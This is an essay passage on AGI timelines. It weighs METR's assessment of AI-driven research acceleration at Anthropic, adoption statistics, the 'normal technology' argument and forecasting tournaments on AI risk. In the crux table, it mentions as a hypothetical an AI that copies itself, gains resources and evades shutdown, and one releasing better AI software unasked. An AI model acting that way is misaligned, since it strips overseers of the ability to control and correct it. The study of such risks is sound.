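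Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. Even taken at face value, Anthropic's figures show Claude completing no research on its own, staff working 12 times as fast, and models improving less than twice as fast. All three findings can be true, because people who finish their own part of a project much sooner may still have to wait for chips, colleagues and decisions.

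Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated how much eight times as much code would raise a researcher's total output. He used standard production functions, including the Cobb–Douglas form, under which a researcher keeps spending the same share of time on code as code gets cheaper. With a coding share of one third, eight times as much code doubles output (8^(1/3) = 2), and with a share of one half it multiplies output by 2.8. Kwa concluded that the gain from coding agents was above twofold in every model he tried. He also wrote that others at METR disagreed and that only Claude had checked his mathematics.

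Kwa assumes that a line of code is as useful and as concise as it was before 2025, which is doubtful. A commenter on Kwa's note describes a team that tests more product ideas than before but finds good ones about as often. According to another exchange there, a researcher who spent half their time on other work could at most double their output of useful code, if code were useless without a matching amount of that other work. An eightfold rise therefore means that other work doesn't limit output much, or that coding used to take up most of the time, or that much of the new code isn't very useful. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that releases rose far less than coding activity, which supports the last explanation, though they weren't studying AI companies.

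The staff estimates are weaker evidence still. When Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain from one of its Mythos models, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked how the question had been worded and how long people had spent answering it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and thought a staff survey in it provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. In a separate survey that month, METR (2026) found that people estimated the value of their work had changed by a factor of 1.4 to 2, but their speed by a factor of 3. A twelvefold gain in speed could therefore mean a much smaller gain in useful research, even if everyone answered carefully.

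### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence so far comes from outside the companies' own reporting. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, tried to establish whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, how much of the change was due to AI, and whether anything would soon stop it. METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

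Anthropic gave METR an unusual amount of access. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what it saw, which included:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and the agents' spending on them
- records of efficiency gains in pre-training and reinforcement learning
- the amounts of training compute, the number of staff, and which staff had contributed to which advances
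- the volume of code, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys
- about 15 interviews with key staff

The main public calculation uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the company's best scores rose before and after October 2025 and found that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Unreleased models affect the result, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. The Haiku 5.5 system card gives a lower figure of 1.7, which excludes the newest models.

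Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. This judgement rests partly on evidence METR couldn't publish.

To decide whether AI was responsible, METR first looked at other causes, and it is confident that training compute didn't start growing faster. It then attributed roughly 80% of the present acceleration to AI. Infobae reports this figure with METR's warning that it is very uncertain. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. Staff told METR that the gains came mainly from AI helping people rather than working alone, though METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

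There are several reasons to hold the estimate loosely:

- **The index.** It covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much better the models have become overall.
- **The baseline.** METR thinks progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast. It also thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025.
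- **The redactions.** Anthropic withheld most of the key evidence, saying that it could help other developers go faster. METR's own researchers disagreed about how to read some of it.
- **The company.** METR studied only Anthropic. It takes no payment for its work, but NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that AI companies have given it model access and tokens.

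An earlier speed-up shows why the cause is hard to establish. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that capabilities had accelerated on three of the four measures it examined, and that the arrival of reasoning models best explained this. But it can't separate the effects of reasoning from those of more reinforcement learning and more run-time compute, because companies introduced all three within a few months of each other. AI progress can therefore double in speed for reasons that have little to do with AI doing research. METR's baseline already includes a year of reasoning models, so their arrival probably doesn't explain all of the new acceleration.

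Anthropic's private estimate of how much AI speeds up its research is close to METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the company told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just under two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR and Anthropic were looking at much of the same data, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish saying that AI is speeding up the company's research "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

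METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

### What a doubled pace means for the date

Suppose a forecaster thought AGI needed eight more years of progress at the old pace. At 1.3 times that pace it would take 6.2 years, at twice the pace 4 years, and at three times the pace 2.7 years. If the pace started at twice the old one and then doubled every year, it would take 1.9 years. Whether the speedup keeps growing therefore matters as much as its current size.

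METR's report is much less informative about whether the acceleration will continue. METR considers further acceleration a significant risk because it found no bottleneck likely to hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months. But it isn't confident in that finding, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more data.

Under the production function, the same evidence could lead to opposite forecasts. Suppose Anthropic's researchers are 12 times as productive and σ is 0.5. Their progress would be 1.85 times as fast, close to what METR measured, but it couldn't exceed 2 times without more compute, so further help from AI would add almost nothing. If researchers are instead only 3.6 times as productive and σ is 1, progress would be 1.9 times as fast, and another tenfold gain in productivity would raise that to 6 times. The staff polls are too unreliable to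 distinguish these cases. The second fits better with METR's doubts about the polls and its failure to find a bottleneck, but METR's measurement of the overall pace doesn't rule out the first.

Whether AGI arrives sooner also depends on what kind of progress has sped up. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow AI abilities, such as doing well on the benchmarks that researchers optimise, from broad ones that are useful across the economy. Suppose AGI needs progress both on well-specified tasks and on everything else, and the two advance side by side. At the old pace, well-specified tasks would take four years and everything else the full eight. Doubling the pace on well-specified tasks would then leave the date unchanged. AGI would arrive sooner only if faster AI research also produced better ways to learn the other abilities. Patel expects that it will, but METR's index can't show whether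 it has begun to.

### Naam's case that the loop is weak

Ramez Naam, a science fiction author and technology forecaster, expects AI to keep improving very quickly compared with other technologies but doubts that it will run away. In an essay for the newsletter Noahpinion, he estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. If he measures strength by something like r × e, the product would now be between 0.1 and 0.2, and AI would eventually make research progress only 11% to 25% faster.

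Naam argues, in part, that AI can't yet do long stretches of research alone. At OpenAI, the length of research task that models completed without help 80% of the time stayed at about 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026. A fully autonomous researcher would have to complete a great many such tasks in sequence over weeks or months. Anthropic's chart likewise shows no research that Claude completed autonomously. Naam accepts that AI makes researchers more productive and that large models can help to train smaller ones, but he finds no good evidence of AI autonomously building a better successor. He thinks a runaway loop would need a major conceptual breakthrough.

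This is strong evidence that AI systems are not yet doing research independently. It is weaker evidence against a rapid acceleration, because METR found one at a company where AI mostly assists people. METR had raised this objection in May, when it said Anthropic's own argument overlooked the chance of a large acceleration before full automation. OpenAI's later figures, which run to October, also show more improvement on research tasks than the flat line Naam describes.

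If the 1.7-fold speed-up from AI implied by METR's figures came entirely from a settled feedback loop, r × e would be about 0.4, and the loop would have to be only two and a half times stronger to sustain itself. But the speed-up may not come from a loop at all. Suppose a new coding agent doubled every researcher's output once and never got any better. Research would go twice as fast at first, then slow towards its old growth rate as further improvements got harder. In late 2026 this would look like the early stage of an explosion. The difference would appear over the following year or two, in whether better models made research faster again.

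Forecasts that extrapolate the automation of AI research differ by years. Kwa's simple model from February 2026, described in METR's *Notes*, put 99% automation at around 2032. According to Mowshowitz, Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's chart of Claude's role and got nearly full automation by the end of 2027. That chart covers only a few months, and AI's share of the work can rise quickly while it takes over the easier tasks, then stall on the rest.

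### Ideas that get harder to find

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas doubt an explosion on the more general ground that ideas get harder to find. The standard evidence comes from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who showed in 2020 that research effort had risen in many industries while each researcher produced less progress. Doubling the density of computer chips every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s.

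The chip figures imply an r well above 1, even though every doubling of density took more people than the last. Over about 43 years, density doubled some 21 times while research effort doubled only about four times. That is roughly five doublings of density for each doubling of effort, so r was about 5. In the model, ideas get harder to find at any value of r, because r already includes the rising difficulty. An r above 1 means that improvements come fast enough to outweigh it. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues' figures imply an r of only about a third, so the estimate depends heavily on which industry is measured.

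*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) argues that progress can speed up in calendar time even as each improvement takes more work, provided that more contributors work in parallel and shared methods save them from repeating what others have done. AI should be good at both, since a company can run thousands of copies at once and give each the same notes.

Garicano and Imas's objection is therefore strong if AI software resembles the wider economy, and weak if it resembles chips. But even chip progress, with an r of about 5, never became explosive. Faster chips helped engineers design the next generation, but people still did most of the work, and their numbers grew by only about 7% a year.

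## How fast AI is adopted and whether that affects the date

Chip makers could keep doubling chip density for decades partly because chip sales paid for new factories. AI companies also need paying customers, and most firms have been slow to change how they work. People often confuse how quickly firms will adopt AI with whether slow adoption would delay AGI. A forecaster could expect hospitals to take 30 years to reorganise around AI and still expect AGI in 2028.

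### How slow adoption could delay AGI

Adoption affects the date most directly through money, because revenue helps pay for computing. Anthropic disclosed its finances in October 2026, when it filed for a stock market listing. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* reports that the company has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, which puts the total slightly higher, reports that about half is due by the end of 2030. That is roughly $105 billion a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, or $68 billion a year, so either revenue must grow by more than half or investors must cover the difference.

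If customers stopped increasing their spending, investors would probably become more cautious, and the compute available for training would grow more slowly. If its growth slowed from fourfold to twofold a year, a hundredfold increase would take 6.6 years instead of 3.3.

AI companies can also learn from how customers use their models. In December 2025, Patel relayed a suggestion from the AI researcher Beren Millidge that agents might do jobs and bring what they learn back to a shared model. But Patel expected the first thousand consulting agents to each learn a great deal and the next thousand much less. If that's right, an AI company needs varied customers more than it needs adoption across the whole economy. Anthropic may already have enough of them. More than half of Fortune 500 companies each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over the year to September, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI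 safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026). Getting permission to learn from these customers may be harder, since many businesses don't want AI companies to train on their data.

Finally, some definitions of AGI include its economic effects, and under those definitions slow adoption delays AGI. The Information reported in 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to count AGI as achieved only once OpenAI had systems that could generate $100 billion in profits. The LEAP and AI Futures Project milestones depend only on what AI can do, so slow adoption can't delay them in this way.

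People who expect AGI soon reply that a company automating its own research needs no outside adopters. It can change how it works without waiting for approval from a customer's lawyers or a regulator. In September, Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code, and in the third quarter the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, according to Mint. As the studies of developers' output found, an increase in code doesn't mean an equal increase in useful work. But Anthropic has reorganised around AI far sooner than most of its customers have. If automated research is enough to reach AGI, outside adoption matters mainly because the revenue pays for chips.

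That reply also weakens an argument Patel made in 2025. AI companies were paying to teach models skills like making PowerPoint slides. Patel took this as a sign that they didn't really expect to automate their best researchers soon, since a researcher doesn't need to make a consultant's slides. But a company that expected to automate its researchers soon might still want consultants as customers, to pay for the computing its automated researchers would use.

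### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor made the best-known case for slow adoption in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that AI will change society as earlier general-purpose technologies did, over decades and through the work of many people and institutions. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" too, so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

Their account separates three processes that run at different speeds:

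- Invention produces new methods, such as large language models.
- Application turns the methods into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. This takes longer than it seems, because a model that does well in an evaluation may still make a poor product.
- Diffusion spreads the products through the economy. Individuals first learn to use them, and then organisations and laws change to make the most of them.

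Organisational and legal change is the hardest to predict because it often requires many people to agree, and better inventions don't remove that obstacle. In their September 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They collected about 50 examples of software that predicts what will happen to people and is used to make decisions about them, in areas including criminal justice, insurance and child protection. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods rather than modern machine learning. One reason for caution is that complex models can fail in ways that testing doesn't reveal. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a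 tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in one hospital system. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already spotted.

The claim is about dangerous uses, not every use in a dangerous industry. In a US Census Bureau survey covering late September and early October 2026, 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses had used AI in the previous two weeks, compared with 24.6% of all businesses, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The survey counts a clinic that uses AI to draft letters the same as one that uses it to diagnose patients.

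This theory is mostly about when AI will transform the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor write in the guide that "impacts will be slow and gradual even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". They also make the stronger claim that AI improving itself won't lead to superintelligence, because some of the bottlenecks to building powerful systems, as well as to deploying them, lie outside the technology. Slow adoption would delay AGI itself if the missing abilities can be learned only in real workplaces, but not if researchers can find a better learning method using the data and chips they already have.

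Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in *Import AI 458* (2026) that AI can't be treated as a normal technology if it advances as far as he expects. The disagreement about how fast AI will spread therefore depends partly on the disagreement about how capable it will become.

### What happened when factories got electricity

Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is the electrification of American factories. Thomas Edison opened a central power station in New York in 1882. At the time, a typical factory had one steam engine, which turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. The machines that used the most power had to be near the engine, regardless of their place in the order of work.

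When factory owners first bought electric motors, many replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but changed little else. The large gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of production, put them in cheaper single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest.

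In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David traced the delay between the arrival of electric power and faster productivity growth. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power for American factory machinery in 1899 and about half twenty years later. Manufacturing productivity grew much faster in the 1920s. IDEO's *Management Strategies for Normal Technologies* puts the delay at nearly 40 years from Edison's first power station.

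Applying that figure to AI is problematic for three reasons. Part of the wait was for the technology, since electricity was expensive in the 1880s and most factories couldn't get it from a power station, whereas any office with an internet connection can use AI. Factory owners also had a good reason to keep using buildings designed for steam until the buildings wore out, while a firm can replace its software without moving. Finally, a sufficiently capable AI could help a firm redesign its work and train its staff, which electric motors couldn't do for factories.

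The case is good evidence that a firm can buy a useful technology and gain little until it reorganises, but much weaker evidence that reorganising around AI will take 40 years. Contracts, regulations and habits can still slow a firm that has no building to replace, but nobody knows by how much.

### Slow adoption as a sign of missing ability

Patel thinks the comparison with earlier technologies is the wrong one. In the December 2025 essay, he called slow diffusion a "cope", an excuse for models that couldn't yet do most valuable work outside coding. The argument runs as follows:

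1. AGI could do what a skilled worker does, so taking it on would be like hiring someone.
2. It would be easier than hiring. An AI could read a firm's messages and files in minutes, and a firm that had found a good one could run another copy without the risk of choosing a bad candidate.
3. Firms already hire people all the time, so they would take up AGI quickly.
4. They haven't taken up current models that way, so those models must lack abilities that workers have.

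Patel also quotes the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who argues that skilled, enterprising immigrants fit into an economy immediately and that AGI could do so in the same way.

The argument works against the claim that today's models are already as capable as workers and firms just haven't noticed. American employers hire about five million people a month, so they can clearly absorb new workers much faster than they absorbed electric motors. But skilled immigrants can't always start work immediately. A foreign-trained surgeon, however good, may need years of exams and further training before a hospital can employ them. Where the law requires a licensed person, firms couldn't use even an AI that was a perfect substitute until the law changed.

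Firms also sometimes ignore tools that would help them. For *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (2017), David Atkin, Azam Chaudhry and colleagues invented a cutting tool that wasted less artificial leather and gave it to a random group of football makers in Sialkot, Pakistan. Nearly all the firms would have gained from it, but few were using it 15 months later. The cutters earned a fixed amount per piece, and the tool slowed them down at first. Some misled their employers about how useful it was. Adoption rose significantly when the researchers offered one cutter and one printer at each firm about a month's wages for showing the owner that they could use the tool.

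According to Narayanan and Kapoor's guide, OpenAI had offered reasoning models for nearly a year before GPT-5 came out, but hardly anyone used them. Users had to know when to select them. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 started choosing automatically between quick answers and longer reasoning.

So slow adoption alone can't show that an ability is missing. But both examples involve tools that existing workers had to choose or learn to use, while Patel's argument is about replacing a worker. A firm with an AI that could do a football cutter's whole job wouldn't need the old cutters to cooperate. The examples explain slow adoption of current assistants better than they would explain slow adoption of AGI. Adoption could be slow for years while AI needs help from staff, then speed up sharply once it can work without them.

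### What the adoption figures measure

Surveys put the share of firms or workers using AI anywhere from about a fifth to over three-quarters, largely because they count different things. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, compares three American surveys. The table adds newer Census results and an international survey from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026).

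| What the survey counts | Share | Period |
|---|---|---|
| US employer firms that used AI in any business function in the past two weeks (Census Bureau) | 17.3%, rising to 24.6% | November 2025 to early October 2026 |
| The same, among firms with at least 250 employees | 40.7%, averaged over six surveys | To early October 2026 |
| The same, weighted by how many people each firm employs | 32% | November 2025 to January 2026 |
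| US workers who use generative AI for work | 41%, and 12% daily | November 2025 |
| US workers whose firm uses any AI, according to executives | 78% | November 2025 |
| US, UK, German and Australian firms that actively use AI, according to executives | 69% | Published February 2026 |

The Census figure is low partly because it counts a three-person shop and a national bank equally. According to Allen, about 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, while the 0.9% with at least 250 employ more than half the workforce. Allen thinks differences in who is sampled and counted are probably the main reason the surveys disagree. But *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a paper based on the Census survey, finds that weighting firms by their staff raises the figure only from 18% to 32%. This is still far below the executives' 78%, so the wording of the questions and the choice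 of respondents probably matter a lot too.

The Census survey is the best of these for following change, though its wording has changed twice. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) explains that the survey asked about AI "in producing goods or services" until November 2025 and then about AI in any business function, which immediately raised the figures. Since October 2026, following an order from President Trump, it has asked about "Super Intelligence", with a note that this used to be called AI. The share answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9% in the first survey after that change, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*, though nobody has shown that the new name was the cause. The latest survey puts the share of firms using AI at 25.0%. If that share kept growing at the previous year's pace, half of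 American firms would be using AI in about three years.

Most users also don't use it much. Among firms that had adopted AI by January, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions. Executives in the four-country survey used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. In an August 2026 survey of small businesses that had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme, 86% used AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their main operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). Those businesses aren't typical, but there is probably a similar gap between trying AI and depending on it at other firms.

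AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than adoption. Anthropic's revenue was $4.59 billion in all of 2025, then $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and about $17 billion in the third. These figures are more reliable than most revenue reports because they come from filings with the American financial regulator. Anthropic estimates that 5–7% of this year's revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, probably including other AI companies that trained their own models on Claude's answers.

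Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss in the first half of 2026 is a poor guide to whether customers cover its costs. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes The Register as reporting that $72.4 billion of the loss was an accounting adjustment for the company's rising valuation. The operating loss was $693 million.

OpenAI's current revenue is less certain. In September, Axios cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion, less than seven weeks after another report had put it above $40 billion. Annual recurring revenue projects a recent level of sales over a full year, so it can differ from what a company earned in the past twelve months.

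### Three readings of the same numbers

Revenue can grow this fast without most firms changing much, because a few customers can spend heavily. A Fortune 500 company counts as a large Anthropic customer if it spends $100,000, which is about the annual cost of one office worker. Allen suggests that heavy use in a few fields, such as software engineering, might be enough to justify current investment in AI.

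On Narayanan and Kapoor's account, AI is a general-purpose technology at an early stage, so AI companies' revenue should rise before their customers' productivity does. Companies can buy AI products quickly, but they take longer to reorganise around them. Productivity could then keep improving for years even if models stopped getting better. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues also expect gradual change. On average, they predict that AI will raise their firms' productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

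In 2025, Patel took AI companies' low revenue as evidence that their models were weak. He said it was 10,000 times smaller than the tens of trillions of dollars that knowledge workers earn each year. That exaggerated the gap even then. If those wages total $30 trillion, a ten-thousandth is $3 billion, less than Anthropic alone earned that year. Anthropic's third-quarter sales and the reported figure for OpenAI now come to about $138 billion a year, or about 1/220 of those wages. Patel had expected revenue in the hundreds of billions by 2030, so revenue is well ahead of his forecast.

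The remaining gap also makes models look less capable than they are. If an AI does $1,000 worth of work and competition pushes its price down to $10, the company earns $10. Patel himself expected fierce competition between AI companies to continue. Revenue is therefore reasonable evidence that customers find models more useful than they did a year ago, but it doesn't measure what share of a worker's job the models can do.

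Forecasters who expect AI research to be automated before other work care less about how many firms use AI. AI companies' rising revenue matters to them because it pays for chips and, as Kokotajlo has argued, suggests that customers are buying real capabilities. They can accept that most other companies report no productivity gain, as long as that revenue continues.

New firms could help show whether AI adoption is slow because companies take time to reorganise or because the models still lack some abilities. A company founded in 2027 has no old procedures to replace and no existing staff to persuade. If current models can already do most of an accountant's or an insurance clerk's job, new firms designed around AI should be able to serve many more customers per employee than established firms and take business from them quickly. If they hire people for the same work instead, the models probably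 still lack something. The evidence would be clearest in lightly regulated markets, because regulation can slow new firms too. A new hospital, for example, faces the same safety rules as an old one.

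## Structured adversarial collaborations and what they found

One forecaster can take slow adoption as a sign of cautious firms and another as a sign of weak models, partly because neither said beforehand which figures would change their mind. An adversarial collaboration is meant to prevent this by having people who disagree design and carry out a study together, under rules they agree on in advance.

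The psychologist Daniel Kahneman introduced the term "adversarial collaboration". Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, describe it as a method in which "opposing scientists jointly design decisive tests". Each side first has to describe the other's view fairly. Both then agree which results would move them towards the other's position, and a neutral umpire often enforces the rules.

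A good test must be one on which every side makes a prediction, and such tests can be hard to find. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which reports an experiment from a collaboration between proponents of rival theories of consciousness, explains that an experiment may test one theory directly while the others need extra assumptions to predict anything. Looking for a test that suits everyone can also push researchers towards side issues. AGI forecasters could likewise settle on a benchmark that everyone can forecast but nobody thinks matters much.

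Scientists rarely abandon their theories, even when they can test them by experiment. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports how scholars answered when asked whether their collaboration had shifted their own or their adversary's beliefs. About 34% described some shift, 24% described none, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated. One scholar in this last group said the work had shown when each side's intuition holds.

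Forecasters can't yet test predictions about 2100, so they use questions about nearer events. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried this twice with AI. Both projects were about the risk of catastrophe rather than when AGI will arrive, though the second also collected forecasts relevant to timelines.

### The tournament of 2022

The institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Superforecasters and specialists forecast threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear weapons and biological risks. They discussed their forecasts with each other and had incentives to share persuasive arguments.

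The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance that it would cause human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much.

Rosenberg and colleagues point out that the two groups often agreed about AI in the near term. They were at least closer on when an AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which experts expected in 2030 and superforecasters in 2035. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores in July 2025, so the experts' forecast was five years too late and the superforecasters' was ten. That slightly favours the experts' judgement of near-term progress, but it doesn't show which group is right about extinction.

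Critics doubted that the tournament had fairly tested whether participants could persuade each other. Scott Alexander suggested that many participants were new to the arguments about AI and couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. Other commenters complained that discussion dwindled and that the experts knew too little about machine learning.

### The 2023 collaboration

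The follow-up study, by Rosenberg and colleagues, was smaller and covered only AI. The 11 sceptics had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were specialists. The researchers expected the other 11 participants to give existential catastrophe more than a 10% chance. Most of this worried group did research on AI safety or related subjects, and the researchers began looking for them by taking recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. Because the researchers chose people from opposite ends of the debate, the gap between the groups doesn't show how far AI experts in general disagree.

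The project lasted eight weeks, in April and May 2023. Participants could work between three and ten paid hours a week. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. The sceptics began by reading a series of essays on why this century may be the most important in history, and most attended three question sessions with experts on AI risk. Everyone debated on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes.

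Their forecasts of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 changed little:

| | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| Median at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Mean at the start | 28.4% | 0.54% |
| Mean at the end | 23.8% | 0.46% |
| Range at the end | 2.4% to 55% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The medians moved slightly closer, but the debate was only part of the reason. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. One of these three went from 60% to 30%, the largest change in the study. Another worried participant, who went from 65% to 55%, credited the project's discussions and short forecasting exercises.

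Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error. One sceptic who started at 0.000001% estimated a 50% chance that events over the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upwards. They realised this meant their forecast was already too low and multiplied it by ten.

### The strongest cruxes

Rosenberg and colleagues scored the candidate questions on two measures. Value of information (VOI) is how far one person expects their forecast to move when they learn the answer, and value of discrimination (VOD) is how far the answer should narrow the gap between two people's forecasts. The table gives VOI as a share of what someone would gain from learning whether the catastrophe will happen, and VOD as a share of the gap between a sceptic and a worried participant. A negative VOD means the gap should grow. Every figure is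 a median, and the medians in a row may come from different people.

| Event by 2030 | Probability (worried / sceptics) | VOI (worried / sceptics) | VOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluator finds that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory | 25% / 1% | 1.35% / 0.90% | 5.4% |
| At least two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% / 2% | 2.04% / 0.00% | 2.1% |
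| Within one month, the compute needed for a top score on a leading benchmark falls 100-fold | 15% / 2% | 0.06% / 0.00% | 1.4% |
| The tournament's median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 0.43% / 1.15% | 0.6% |
| The US adopts at least four of 12 proposed AI policies | 65% / 15% | 0.40% / 0.01% | −7.1% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their forecasts of catastrophe | 20% / 3% | 2.43% / 0.00% | −10.3% |

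The question about self-copying AI was the most useful one for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a worried participant. The next best question, about an AI that writes and releases better AI software without being asked, was the most useful for seven pairs.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with the median pair, a sceptic they call Blake and a worried participant they call Yael. Blake put the chance of catastrophe at 0.20% and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points.

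1. Blake thought there was a 15% chance that evaluators would find these abilities by the end of 2030. Yael put it at 31.5%. The compromise between their odds is 22%.
2. If evaluators found them, Yael's forecast of catastrophe would rise to 30.5% and Blake's to 0.22%. The gap would widen to about 30 points.
3. If they didn't, Yael's forecast would fall to 19.4% and Blake's would barely change. The gap would narrow to about 19 points.
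4. Weighting the two results by 22% and 78% gives an expected gap of 21.7 points, about one point less than before.

The published reduction is 1.2 points, which seems to come from applying the 5.35% fall in disagreement on the study's logarithmic scale to the 22.7-point gap. Either way, the best question in the study would leave about 95% of the gap.

Blake and Yael would end up closer mainly because the answer is more likely to be "no", which would make Yael less worried. The question would reduce disagreement much more for some other pairs. For one sceptic at 1.1% and one worried participant at 30%, it would remove about 23% of the disagreement on the logarithmic scale, largely because one of them gave a "yes" a 1% chance and the other gave it 55%.

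Asking whether safety researchers would become less worried would be expected to widen the gap, although the worried group found the question highly informative. One worried participant would lower their forecast from 30% to 15% if the researchers became less worried, and raise it to about 34% if they didn't. The sceptic in the same pair wouldn't move either way and gave the researchers only a 1% chance of changing their minds. So the researchers will most likely stay as worried as they are, leaving the two participants further apart.

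### Four explanations for the gap that remained

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four possible reasons for the lasting disagreement:

- The groups hadn't engaged enough or didn't understand each other's arguments.
- They expected different things to happen by 2030.
- They expected different things to happen in the longer run.
- They differed more deeply about how to reason and what counts as evidence.

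Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the disagreement. In a survey at the end, participants listed the best three arguments for each side, and the two groups' lists were similar. Both groups said that the sceptics thought extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone would be hard, and that the case for danger was mostly theoretical. Both said that the worried group thought AI was progressing quickly and that nobody knew how to make it reliably safe. However, people can list an argument without understanding it well, and some participants complained that the other group had misunderstood them. The worried group also spent less than half as much time on the project as the sceptics.

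Different expectations for 2030 explain only a little of the disagreement between the groups. The study found no question resolving by then that would remove more than about 5–10% of it. Six questions had no informational value for the median participant in either group, including whether American economic growth would average at least 4% a year.

This weak result is partly arithmetic, because sceptics so close to zero were always going to find most questions uninformative. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of later moving to 1% or higher, since their current forecast would then have to be above 0.1%.

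The next part covers the longer run in detail because it matters more and is where the study is most useful for understanding AGI timelines.

The evidence for deeper differences in reasoning is suggestive. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that chains of theoretical argument usually fail in practice. The worried participants put more trust in such arguments and pointed out that the arrival of humans had been disastrous for many other species. One participant noticed that the groups also calculated the risk differently. Sceptics listed the steps needed for extinction and multiplied their probabilities, while worried participants did the same with the steps needed for survival. With four independent steps at 50% each, the sceptics' method gives a 6% chance of extinction and the worried participants' method gives 94%.

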